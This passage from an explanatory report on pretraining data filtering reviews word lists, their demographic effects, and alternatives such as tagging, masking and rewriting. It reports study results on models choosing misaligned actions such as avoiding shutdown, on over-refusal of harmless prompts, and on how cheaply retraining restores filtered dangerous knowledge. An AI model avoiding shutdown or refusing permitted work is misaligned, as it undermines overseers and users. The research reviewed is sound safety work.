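| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on Reddit links | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The Shutterstock list removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate for men. It also removed fewer mentions of post-colonial people than of Westerners, while Hatebase removed more. This fits the lists' contents, since Shutterstock's is mostly sexual words and Hatebase's is mostly slurs.

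Some of the difference between women and men comes from pornography. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, but it was not in the top five before filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text is not necessarily bad. The list probably also removed many mentions of men called Dick. Without these mistakes, the removal rate for men would be lower and the gap between the sexes wider.

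The Shutterstock list had very little effect on the balance of the corpus. Women received 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and 21.2% after. The filter based on Reddit links, which is not designed to detect harmful language, changed the balance about ten times as much, raising women's share to 24.7% because it removed more mentions of men. It would be a poor substitute for a harm filter, though, because it removed 45% of the sentences but kept 69% of those that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged.

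These figures probably understate the losses under C4's rule, since they too count single sentences instead of whole pages. The study also covers only people in Wikidata, most of whom are at least slightly famous, so it doesn't count, for example, a woman who describes her own pregnancy on a forum.

### Transgender people and Central Americans

In their 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues searched for named people and for words that state someone's gender or nationality. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender (not transgender) people. It flagged 61.4% of the sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men.

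These rates are far higher than the 2% to 4% in the earlier study because they have a different denominator. Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only for sentences that at least one of their four filters had flagged. A rate of 76.8% therefore means that the Shutterstock list flagged about three-quarters of the sentences about transgender people that any of the filters flagged, not three-quarters of all sentences about transgender people.

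A group can have a higher rate in the audit and still lose less of its writing to the Shutterstock list. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sentences about transgender people and 10,000 about cisgender people. The four filters together flag 100 of the sentences about transgender people, 77 of them because of the list. They flag 200 of the sentences about cisgender people, 97 of them because of the list. The audit's method would give rates of 77% and 48.5%, similar to the real ones. But the list would have flagged only 0.77% of all the sentences about transgender people and 0.97% of all those about cisgender people.

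The true rates may well follow the same pattern as the audit's, since pornographic sites use words for transgender people as labels too, but the audit can't show this. The published rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77%, when they should total at least 100% if each sentence was flagged by at least one of the four filters. Either the calculation included sentences that weren't flagged, or something besides these four filters selected some of them.

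Hatebase, one of the two word lists, had the opposite result, flagging 3.5% of the transgender mentions and 5.7% of the cisgender ones. Stranisci and colleagues explain that the slurs in Hatebase mostly target other groups.

#### Why 99.3% for Central America?

The highest rate in the audit is for Central America. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned the region or its people, compared with 64.7% for North America and 70.9% for the Caribbean. The other three filters flagged between 0.2% (Hatebase) and 8.1% (Dolma's classifier) of the sentences about Central America. Stranisci and colleagues treat this as evidence that filters erase Central Americans.

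A more likely explanation is that most of the sentences came from a few pornographic pages. News about Guatemala or travel advice for Costa Rica would rarely contain a sexual word. In every other region, some sentences entered the sample because Hatebase or Dolma's classifier had flagged them. Almost none did here, though some should have if the sentences came from many ordinary sources. Two of the audit's three chatbot guardrails also flagged more than 95% of the sentences. Hundreds of similar sentences, such as the titles in a video catalogue sorted by nationality, would produce results this uniform.

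The study doesn't give the number of sentences or pages behind the figure. A rate of 0.2% is possible only with at least 400 sentences, and one long catalogue page could supply that many. The margins of error Stranisci and colleagues report don't account for this, because their method treats every sentence as separate evidence, even if hundreds come from one page. The program may also have matched a common name to the wrong person, since it recorded the birthplaces of named people as well as words for nationalities.

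This is still a guess. Anyone with the data could test it by counting the websites involved, or by recalculating the rate with only one sentence per website. Until someone does, the 99.3% is very weak evidence of how filters treat writing about Central America. The transgender figure is worth checking the same way, though it is less extreme and based on a much broader set of sentences.

### How much of the imbalance comes from word lists?

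C4's other cleaning rules removed about 700 million pages, and the word list removed 30 million. Dodge and colleagues measured dialect only before and after applying the word list, so their study doesn't show whether the other rules treated African American English any better. Some could easily have treated it worse. A rule that deletes lines without a full stop tends to remove casual writing, and a language detector that requires 99% confidence that a page is in English may reject an unfamiliar dialect.

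The best evidence on such rules comes from *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024). They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where the owners describe themselves, and recorded the owners' interests, occupations and countries. They then took another page at random from each site and ran ten filters on it. Six of the filters judged quality and four detected English, but none was a list of offensive words.

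This design avoids guessing who people are from how they write. For sites belonging to individuals, the occupation came from the owner's description. But about three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations, and people without a website are missing. Lucy and colleagues also left out race and gender, because few people state them on such pages and a program would often guess wrongly. Their study therefore can't confirm or refute the dialect figures.

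Lucy and colleagues found that even filters with no list of offensive words can remove very different shares of different people's pages. One set of quality rules, first used for Google DeepMind's Gopher model, checks page length, repeated text, whether common English words appear often enough, and similar features. These rules removed 16% of the pages from counsellors' websites but 42% of those from jewellery designers'. By topic, the rate ranged from 19% for law to 47% for women's fashion. In some of the most heavily filtered topics, the researchers found many pages that listed products or had probably relied on pictures. Whatever their background, people who work with images lose more because their pages contain less prose.

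The differences between regions were much smaller. The Gopher rules removed 26% of pages from northern Europe and 31% from eastern Asia. Language detectors also rejected some English pages from countries where English is not the main language, partly because they are designed for pages written in only one language. They could reject a whole page from a Mumbai shop's website because it mixes English and Hindi.

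Much of the imbalance is already there before any filter runs, because some people publish far more on the web than others. Dodge and colleagues traced where a sample of 175,000 pages from C4 were hosted, and just over half were in the United States. For every 1,000 American pages there were 34 from India, one from the Philippines and fewer than one each from Pakistan and Nigeria, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. (Many sites from these countries probably use American servers, so the true gap is smaller. The sample also came from the finished corpus, so some of the gap may be due to filtering.)

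Deas and colleagues think the choice of sources may matter more than filters for African American English as well, because transcripts of natural conversation are rare online. Their counts for 12 corpora also suggest that some quality filters remove a far larger share of the dialect than a word list does. In FineWeb, a large web corpus, the classifier assigned about 0.03% of pages to the dialect. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only FineWeb's educational pages, the share was 0.0009%, about a thirtieth of that. C4's word list reduced the dialect's share by only about a third, from one page in 880 to one in 1,300. Dropping the list would recover about 166,000 of these pages, but nearly 99.9% of the corpus would still be in other kinds of English.

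## What does a model lose or gain when listed text is left out?

Leaving offensive text out of training makes a model less likely to produce it, but also worse at recognising it and possibly harder to correct afterwards. Filters aimed at technical knowledge have worked better. Models trained without text on biological threats knew much less about that subject, even after a good deal of retraining, and did about as well on other subjects.

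To find out what a model loses or gains when listed text is left out, researchers have to train one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then give both the same tests. Counting the removed pages isn't enough, because a model may learn the same things from the pages that remain. Tice and colleagues put the cost of each of their models at about $35,000, and they could afford only one of each kind. Small differences between such models may therefore be due to chance.

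### Producing and recognising toxic text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to find out what toxicity filters do to a model. In one set of experiments, they started from C4 without its word-list filter, scored every page for toxicity with the Perspective classifier, and removed the pages above a chosen score. Their five filters removed between 2% and 39% of the data.

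The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at distinguishing toxic text from harmless text, which a model must do to moderate a forum. The model that did best on every recognition test was trained with the reverse of a normal filter, which removed the 8% of the data that Perspective scored as least toxic. Longpre and colleagues gave each model extra training on labelled examples before testing it, but the heavily filtered models still did worse.

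Heavier filtering also made the models worse at answering questions unrelated to toxicity. Average performance fell by 0.7% when the filter removed 5% of the data, by 2.0% when it removed 24%, and by 2.7% when it removed 39%. Some of this loss may come from having less text, but a separate filter for low-quality writing removed 27% of the data and raised the average by 1.2%, which suggests that the kind of text matters more than the amount. Removing pages at random would have been a fairer comparison.

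Toxic text is often well written. In the Pile, the second corpus in the study, books contained more profanity and sexual content than any other source but ranked among the best for quality. A model trained without the books, which made up about 7% of the corpus, produced less toxic text, but it was worse at recognising such text and scored 2.7% lower on the general questions.

These figures are for a classifier. A word list removes a different mixture of pages, so its effects could be larger or smaller.

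Reducing toxic output can also make a model worse at particular kinds of English. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

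One method of adjusting GPT-2 multiplied its perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Before any adjustment, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on white-aligned versions of the same tweets. Another method raised that ratio to almost 400 at its strongest setting. That setting damages the model too much for practical use, but the gap also widened at milder settings.

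Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments that all four methods use. The people who labelled them often mistook African American English for abuse, and many abusive comments name the minorities they attack. A model that learns from such labels will avoid the dialect and the minorities' names as well as the abuse. None of the four methods filters a pretraining corpus. The closest one trains the model further on non-toxic comments. C4's list could plausibly have a similar effect, since it removed about two-fifths of the pages classified as African American English, but Xu and colleagues didn't test that.

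### Milton's argument, tried on a language model

In 1643 the English Parliament banned printing books without a licence. John Milton objected in his pamphlet *Areopagitica* (1644) that people cannot truly choose what is good without knowing what they are rejecting. He thought bad books could help a sensible reader "to discover, to confute, to forewarn, and to illustrate".

An experiment has tested an idea similar to Milton's, though a language model doesn't choose what to believe in his sense. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suspected that a model trained on some toxic text would be easier to steer away from producing it. They trained models with one billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They then tried several ways of correcting the finished models.

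The simplest correction was an instruction to be respectful. Two others trained the model further, one on examples of good answers and the other on pairs of answers marked better and worse. The last was steering, which finds the direction in a model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushes the activity away from the toxic side as the model writes. The table compares a model trained on C4 alone with one whose training data included 10% from 4chan. Perspective scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

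| Correction | Toxicity, C4 alone | Toxicity, with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, the 4chan model was more toxic than the other model. After every kind of correction it was less toxic, though only very slightly after training on good answers. Under steering, the benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan text and then shrank.

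Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering raised perplexity on web text from about 14 to 25 in the 4chan model, but only from about 13 to 18 in the C4 model, so comparing them at the same strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model under weak steering and the C4 model under medium steering. The 4chan model then had a toxicity score of 16 and a perplexity of about 14, while the C4 model had a toxicity score of 28 and a perplexity of about 15. On a second set of prompts, the two were about equally toxic. The 4chan model's advantage is therefore real in this experiment, but smaller than it appears in the last row of the table.

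Li and colleagues have a geometrical explanation. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space with a limited number of dimensions. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, taken over every other concept *j*

Here *v*ᵢ is the direction of concept *i*, with length 1. Entanglement is 0 if a direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If toxicity is highly entangled, pushing a model away from it also pushes the model away from something harmless.

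When a model has more directions (*N*) than dimensions (*M*), at least one pair of directions must overlap by √[(*N* − *M*) ÷ ((*N* − 1)*M*)] or more. Li and colleagues built a toy model with 12 patterns and four dimensions, for which this minimum is 0.43. When they made some patterns rare in the training data, those patterns became more entangled than the others, and adding examples reduced the difference. On this account, a filter that removes nearly all toxic text makes toxicity a rare pattern, which the model mixes up with other things.

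Results from the language models gave some support to this explanation. Of the 50 vocabulary items closest to the toxicity direction, about 6 were toxic words in the model trained on C4 alone and about 11 in the model trained with the most 4chan text. Under strong steering, prompts designed to provoke harmful answers succeeded 46% of the time against the C4 model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, but with 200 prompts a gap of that size could be due to chance.

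The experiment undermines the assumption that removing abuse from a corpus always makes the final model less abusive. It doesn't show that C4 would have been better without its word list, because 4chan is concentrated abuse and most of the pages the list removed were not.

### Removing knowledge of biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues wanted their models to lack certain facts, regardless of how the models behaved. They were concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A few hundred steps of retraining can usually undo the safeguards that developers add at the end of training. If a model never learned the dangerous material, retraining it to produce that material should be harder.

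Their pipeline first checks each document against a word list and keeps any with fewer than two listed terms. The stricter version removes every document with two or more, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million. In the milder version, a small classifier scores these documents and removes only those above a threshold.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included many more scientific papers. The list alone removed 9.36% of the documents in this second set. The classifier reduced that to 4.96%, keeping nearly half of the documents the list would have removed.

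To test the models, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of questions about biology related to weapons. They first dropped nearly a third of the questions, because three other models could answer them from the four possible answers alone. In a second version of the test, they never showed the model the four answers together, and checked which one it assigned the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

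| Filter | Threat questions, answers shown together | Threat questions, answers scored separately | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List alone throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List alone, then list and classifier in the later part | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Both filtered models fell to about the level of guessing on the harder version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues report no observed loss of unrelated ability, and the averages mostly support this. The general average fell by about half a point with the list alone. The largest drop was 1.7 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, and some of that may be lost biology knowledge. The apparent gain in the last row is probably chance, since nearly all of it comes from one test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

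The filtered models also resisted retraining on the kind of text the filter had removed. The researchers retrained them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of such text and found them more than ten times as resistant as models with the best safeguards added after training. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those safeguards but made no difference to the filtered models.

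This protection is cheap to remove for someone who has the right data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing it would take less than $100 in computing. They treat the 10,000 steps as enough to restore the lost knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues say their models withstood the same run, so the true cost may be higher. Even ten times as much would not stop a determined group. The data is a bigger obstacle, because the experts who compiled the test questions and papers reportedly spent over $200,000.

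Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that predict protein sequences. They removed the proteins of whole groups of viruses from the training data, without using a word list. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect was greater on larger models, the largest of which had 3 billion parameters. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability in every model, for no more than about $80.

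### What the biology filter caught by mistake

O'Brien and colleagues did not measure error rates on their actual training data, but they published two removed documents, chosen at random, from each of six sources. The word list had flagged all twelve, and the classifier had then rejected them. One is an encyclopedia article about a 2020 college basketball tournament that organisers cancelled because of COVID-19. Another is a news story about oil prices during the pandemic. The others include a question about protecting software from copying and a set of French translation exercises that mentions drought monitoring.

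Most of the removed documents were scientific papers, as the researchers intended. The sample includes a review, of obvious medical value, of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. The researchers think most removals from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were mistakes. They accept that the filter probably has a high rate of false matches, and warn that the missing text could affect models in ways that standard tests don't detect.

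The classifier removed these documents because the researchers had very cautiously set it to remove anything scoring above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also trained a model on data filtered with a threshold of 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, compared with the list's 8.42%. By that standard, about eight in nine of the documents that the list flagged were harmless. A language model that judged a sample of flagged documents found nearly the same proportion, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the classifier was trained partly on that model's labels.

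### Removing text about AI

Tice and colleagues used 4,174 questions to test how stories about AI affect a model's behaviour. Each question puts an AI system in a difficult situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the system's developers or users want. The misaligned action usually has some benefit for the system, such as avoiding being switched off. A model choosing at random would pick it half the time.

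They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters. One used unfiltered text, and another used the text left after a word-list filter removed 9.30% of the pretraining documents. The other two used unfiltered text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. These documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The remaining 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect would spread to new situations.

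| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered with the word list | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The filter helped, but the good examples helped far more. Combining the two helped only slightly more, and most of that extra gain disappeared once the researchers trained the models to act as assistants. After that training, the model that had seen extra stories of bad behaviour made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, which is consistent with the 4chan experiment.

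The good examples also lowered scores on general tests. After assistant training, the unfiltered model averaged 49% on seven of these tests, the filtered model averaged 48%, and the models given good examples averaged between 45% and 47%, depending on when the researchers added the examples. All these models chose between two stated options, which is much simpler than acting on their own over many steps.

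The word list removed any document that contained a term such as "large language model" or the name of an AI company. It also removed any document that contained both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a word from another group, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "goals". The two words could be anywhere in the text. A page about a school robotics club and its goals for the year would match, and so would an ecologist's account of using a robot to study an animal that kills its prey.

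Tice and colleagues found that the list mostly caught writing about science, software, biology and ecology, and military and government matters. One removed document reports on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI and mentions a robot that finds land mines. The filter's rules covered general discussion of AI, so this removal was intended. But a developer who wanted to remove only stories about evil machines would also lose this report, including the arguments people made at the meeting for using AI responsibly. The researchers did not count how many matches were off-topic, so their figures don't show how much harmless text the 9.30% contains.

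### The case for word lists

These experiments supply the best arguments for using a word list. The first is that it takes little computation. Looking up words needs only ordinary processors, and O'Brien and colleagues' list cleared almost 92% of the pretraining documents before the classifier examined any. Even when they used the classifier throughout, building and running the whole pipeline added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. Running a classifier over every document would take far more computation.

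People can also inspect a word list, as critics of C4 did. Anyone who has the list can find out which word caused a document to be removed and argue that the word should be taken off. A classifier's score of 0.02 doesn't show what in the document led to that score.

The third argument is the lists' high recall, which was 98% for the biology list and 100% for Tice and colleagues' list. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because the biology terms came from the same collection of papers as most of the test documents, and Tice and colleagues kept adding to their list until it caught every example. Recall also depends on the subject. A virology paper can hardly avoid technical terms, but hate speech can be worded politely, without any listed word.

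A developer with plenty of text can also tolerate low precision. When O'Brien and colleagues removed 8% of the documents, their model scored only about half a point lower on general tests. This defence doesn't work for a corpus in a language with little text online, or for a group whose writing is already scarce. It is also weaker now that a classifier that takes little compute can recover many of the documents that a list flags. A list is easiest to defend as the first step of a filter, where a match leads to a closer look instead of a deletion.

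### Knowledge or manners?

Filtering works well for biology, yet some toxic text can be useful in training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what the developer wants to prevent. A precise scientific fact appears in only a few documents, and a model that hasn't been trained on them can't easily work it out. A tendency such as rudeness doesn't require precise knowledge, because a model can form an insult using words from harmless text. Removing the worst examples therefore doesn't remove the ability, and may leave the model less able to recognize what to avoid.

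They tested part of this idea on models that another group had trained on text filtered for harmful content. Those models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones, and they could still give harmful answers when prompted with a few examples.

The other experiments fit this explanation only partly. Filtering reduced toxic output in Longpre and colleagues' models and misaligned choices in Tice and colleagues' models, and both are tendencies. Perhaps filtering weakens a tendency without making the change last or making later correction easier. The studies also differ in too many ways to settle the question. Li and colleagues used much smaller models than O'Brien and colleagues. They measured how easily they could correct a fault, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how well a model withstood an attempt to restore one. A better test would filter the same corpus for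 both kinds of target and retrain all the models in the same way.

If the explanation is right, it counts against lists of obscenities in particular. Developers use these lists to make a model's language more polite, but the lists also remove medical and legal pages, along with the facts in them. The model could still pick up bad language from other text or from its users, but the rarer facts would still be missing. Common advice, such as using a condom, would probably remain on pages without a listed word.

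Longpre and colleagues' results offer only weak support for the worry that filtering removes medical text a model needs. Their models did between 2.5% and 3.3% worse on biomedical questions under four of the five toxicity filters. But the loss was 3.0% when the filter removed 5% of the data and 2.5% when it removed 39%. If missing medical text were the cause, the stricter filter should have caused the larger loss.

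## What can be done instead of deleting?

Developers can set doubtful text aside, label it, hide only the offending words or rewrite it. Editors and librarians have done something like each of these. In experiments on small models, labels cut the toxicity of the output to about a thirteenth, and hiding passages did less damage to what the models learned about related subjects than deleting whole documents. Rewriting abusive text can preserve the facts in it, but it can also add errors that nobody notices. None of these experiments used the pages that C4's word list removed.

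### Moving the text aside

In the 1670s, scholars under Pierre Huet began the Delphin classics, a series of Latin texts for the Dauphin, the eldest son of Louis XIV. The editors added notes and simple Latin paraphrases, and took obscene passages out of the main text. The 1685 Catullus that printed its obscene lines at the back belonged to this series. In *Don Juan*, Byron mocked an edition of this kind, probably the Delphin Martial of 1680, for moving the "grosser parts" into an appendix, which, as The New York Review of Books quotes him, saves "the trouble of an index". The later Loeb edition of Martial, with Latin and English texts, inadvertently made the obscenities easy to spot too, by translating them into Italian.

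These appendices did little to protect schoolboys, but they preserved the poems. National libraries were stricter. From the mid-nineteenth century, the British Museum locked obscene books in its Private Case, and until the 1960s it left them out of the public catalogue, so readers had to know already that a book existed. The French national library kept its obscene books in a section called *Enfer*, or Hell, but the poet Guillaume Apollinaire and two colleagues published a catalogue of it in 1913, so readers could find out what to ask for.

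A developer can do something similar by publishing the removed pages, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* gives the dataset's size as 380 gigabytes before the word list was applied and 305 gigabytes after, so the removed pages would fit on a cheap memory stick. Keeping them easy to search takes more effort, and the researchers promised to host their index only until the end of 2021.

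The comparison with an appendix is loose, because a pupil could turn to the back of the book, whereas a model learns only from the pages its developer chose. The published set mainly helps auditors and the next developer. It can also help repair a finished model. The retraining that restored the lost ability of the protein models built by Maiwald and colleagues made the one they checked only slightly worse at predicting other proteins. In *DETER* (2026), a study of medical text, the largest filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers after about 100,000 tokens of them, roughly the length of a novel. (A model can predict medical prose without knowing much medicine, so this is a fairly low bar.)

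If a filter targets dangerous knowledge, making the gap easy to repair is a drawback, so a restricted collection is a better pattern than an appendix. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a version retrained on the missing text. Maiwald and colleagues describe a related technique in which developers confine a risky subject to a small part of the model during training, then remove that part from the public version.

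### Labelling the text

A label leaves the text in place and adds guidance on how to read it. A preface does this for a whole book, and a dictionary's usage note does it for one word. The dispute over Roald Dahl also ended with a kind of label. Later in 2023, Penguin reissued 17 of his books in their older wording as the Roald Dahl Classic Collection, while Puffin kept selling the edited texts. Parents could choose either if they knew the two series differed.

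Instead of deleting text from training data, developers can tag it with a special token that marks it as acceptable or not. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored every sentence with the Detoxify classifier and put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it. They then trained a model on all the tagged sentences. The model learns how likely a sentence is after each tag, *p*(sentence | tag), rather than how likely it is in general, *p*(sentence). To get polite text, the researchers gave the model the good tag to start from.

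Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences that begin "My boss is", and 100 of them are insults. A model trained without tags will complete those words with an insult about 10% of the time. Now suppose a classifier tags 95 of the insults as bad, wrongly tags 45 of the 900 harmless sentences as bad, and tags the rest as good. The 860 sentences tagged good include five insults, and the 140 tagged bad include 95. A model that learns these proportions will produce an insult 0.6% of the time after the good tag and 68% of the time after the bad one. It still learns from all 1,000 sentences, including any facts in the insulting ones.

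The 45 mistaken tags do less harm than 45 deletions would, but they still affect what the model writes. If a classifier often tags African American English or reclaimed slurs as bad, the model will learn that language but avoid it whenever it is prompted with the good tag. Anyone who controls the tag can also ask for text tagged as bad.

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of the output was 0.0141 without tags and 0.0011 with them. Tags also gave a better balance between low toxicity and general ability than document filtering or three other training methods. But the researchers used the same classifier, Detoxify, to assign the tags and score the output, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding text that Detoxify rates as toxic, whether or not it is harmful.

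In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scattered a single warning tag through the unsafe pages in their training data, at 5% of positions, and never put it in safe pages. Their models had 1.7 billion parameters. When the trained model writes, a program can compare several possible continuations and discard the half most likely to lead to the tag.

The researchers combined the tag with other changes to the training text. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after some safety training followed by training on maths problems, which tends to weaken safeguards. From the third row on, each row adds something to the row above.

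| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of less safe pages | 33.6% |
| Plus examples of refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus the warning tag | About 8% |

Deleting everything but the safest pages made the model slightly worse than no filtering, which fits the 4chan experiment described earlier. Adding the tag only at the end of training left the rate at about 30%, so the tag seems to be needed from the start.

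In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added comments to the training text, much like a preface or marginal notes. A language model wrote short first-person comments on about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus, judging each document by a written set of values. Half of the text it commented on was harmful and half harmless. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55% to the corpus.

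In a test with moral dilemmas, a model trained with these comments from the start chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model. Filtering out the harmful documents did not produce a similar improvement. Third-person comments, which are more like an editor's notes, barely improved a smaller model's answers to questions about the written values. The comments seem to work by training the model to speak in a particular voice, unlike a preface, which only informs the reader.

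Labels may also make a model refuse too often. Maini and colleagues found no such effect in 300 harmless requests. On other tests, Minder and colleagues found that the *Safety Pretraining* model refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, about twice the rate of their own models. A different final stage of training lowered this rate to 17.3%, but more attacks then succeeded.

### Hiding the passage and keeping the page

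Thomas Bowdler cut words and speeches but kept the play. Token-level filtering does something similar, with a classifier that marks unwanted tokens inside a document. Rathi and Radford compared two ways of treating the marked tokens. One is loss masking, in which the model reads them but gets no training in producing them. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which measures how badly it predicts each token from the ones before. Masking leaves the marked tokens out of the sum:

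Loss = −Σ *m*ₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *m*ₜ is 0 if the classifier marked it and 1 if not. The other method, removal, also replaces every marked token with a placeholder, which keeps the token out of the model's input.

If Mercutio's joke about the clock were masked, a model would read it and learn to predict the Nurse's outrage from it, but would not learn to make the joke. Removing the joke would leave a visible gap before her reply. Bowdler's "point of noon" made the scene harder to understand than either method would, because it hid the fact that something was missing.

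Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, as a stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. After they removed medical tokens from the training data of their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could predict medical papers equally well with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation. When they deleted whole documents instead, an unfiltered model needed about a thirtieth. In models of 521 million parameters, token removal also did less damage to biology than document deletion for the same loss of medical knowledge. It still damaged biology slightly, but it did not lower the largest models' scores in other subjects.

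Token removal was also harder to undo. In the study, restoring the medical ability took about nine times as much medical text after token removal as after document filtering, and about four times as much as after masking.

The researchers then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal learned the distinction well and refused medical questions twice as often as a model trained without filtering. The model trained with whole-document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

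This method needs a classifier that uses context, since "virus" can be a medical or a computing term. The best classifier's labels differed from the researchers' own on 11% of tokens, and adding more errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by marking more tokens, but this also removes more harmless text. Running the classifier took a small fraction of the computation used for training, though far more than looking up words on a list.

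The results may not carry over to slurs. Rathi and Radford point out that a model can easily tell medical terms it has never seen from familiar text, whereas a model trained without abuse has still seen most of the words that abusers use. Masking could still keep a large amount of harmless text, though. C4's list removed about 42 billion tokens from 30 million pages. If those pages had an average of five listed words each, and each word were one token, masking only the matches would affect about 150 million tokens, or 0.4% of that text. But it would also leave nearly all the pornography in place, so a developer would need to mask whole passages on some pages and single words on others.

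### Rewriting the text

A developer can also use a language model to rewrite abusive text without the abuse. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, did this with 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan. The average Perspective toxicity score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 for conversations that the same model wrote from scratch. The rewritten messages were about as varied as the originals, while the conversations written from scratch shared about three times as many word pairs with one another.

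A smaller model trained on the rewritten messages correctly answered 92% of questions about facts from the originals. This is encouraging, but the rewriting model had picked out those facts itself, so the test would miss any it overlooked. In a separate test, the researchers asked a model to remove personal details from computer code, and it sometimes replaced a harmless variable name with a placeholder, which can break a program.

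Rewriting also takes the most computation of any option. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it takes at most about a third as much as a full training run on the same text. Developers can reduce this by using smaller models, and they can reuse the rewritten text.

An example from Maini and colleagues shows how a rewrite can lose information. The original web page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It says that the picture shows three Black victims, two hanging and one on the ground, and that Americans bought such postcards as souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about a picture of "some people hanging from trees", and the parent explains that some people long ago did hurtful things because of racism. The printed excerpt leaves out the town, the year, the number of victims and the souvenir trade. It also adds the trees, which the original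 page doesn't mention and which are wrong, because the mob used a lamp post. A model trained only on the rewrite would learn that lynching was wrong, but it would learn less about what happened in Duluth and get one detail wrong.

How often this happens depends on the rewriting model and on whether anyone checks its output. *Text Detoxification* (2025) reports that language models often restructure a whole text when asked to remove abuse, and may lose some of its meaning. *AraDetox* (2026) presents a collection of rewritten texts in several Arabic dialects and reports that human reviewers found most of them kept their meaning.

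Rewriting can also remove a writer's voice. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), a paper on the Hakka language, predicts that AI rewriting will reduce dialect and cultural markers even where the meaning survives. Although this is only a hypothesis, it is a good reason not to rewrite text in African American English, which is already scarce.

The Basel Talmud and Ballantine's *Fahrenheit 451* did lasting damage because readers mistook the altered text for the original. Developers can avoid this more easily than printers could, by keeping the originals and labeling every rewritten document.

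### Comparing the options

| Method | Historical counterpart | Cost | Can the original come back? | Harmless text at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
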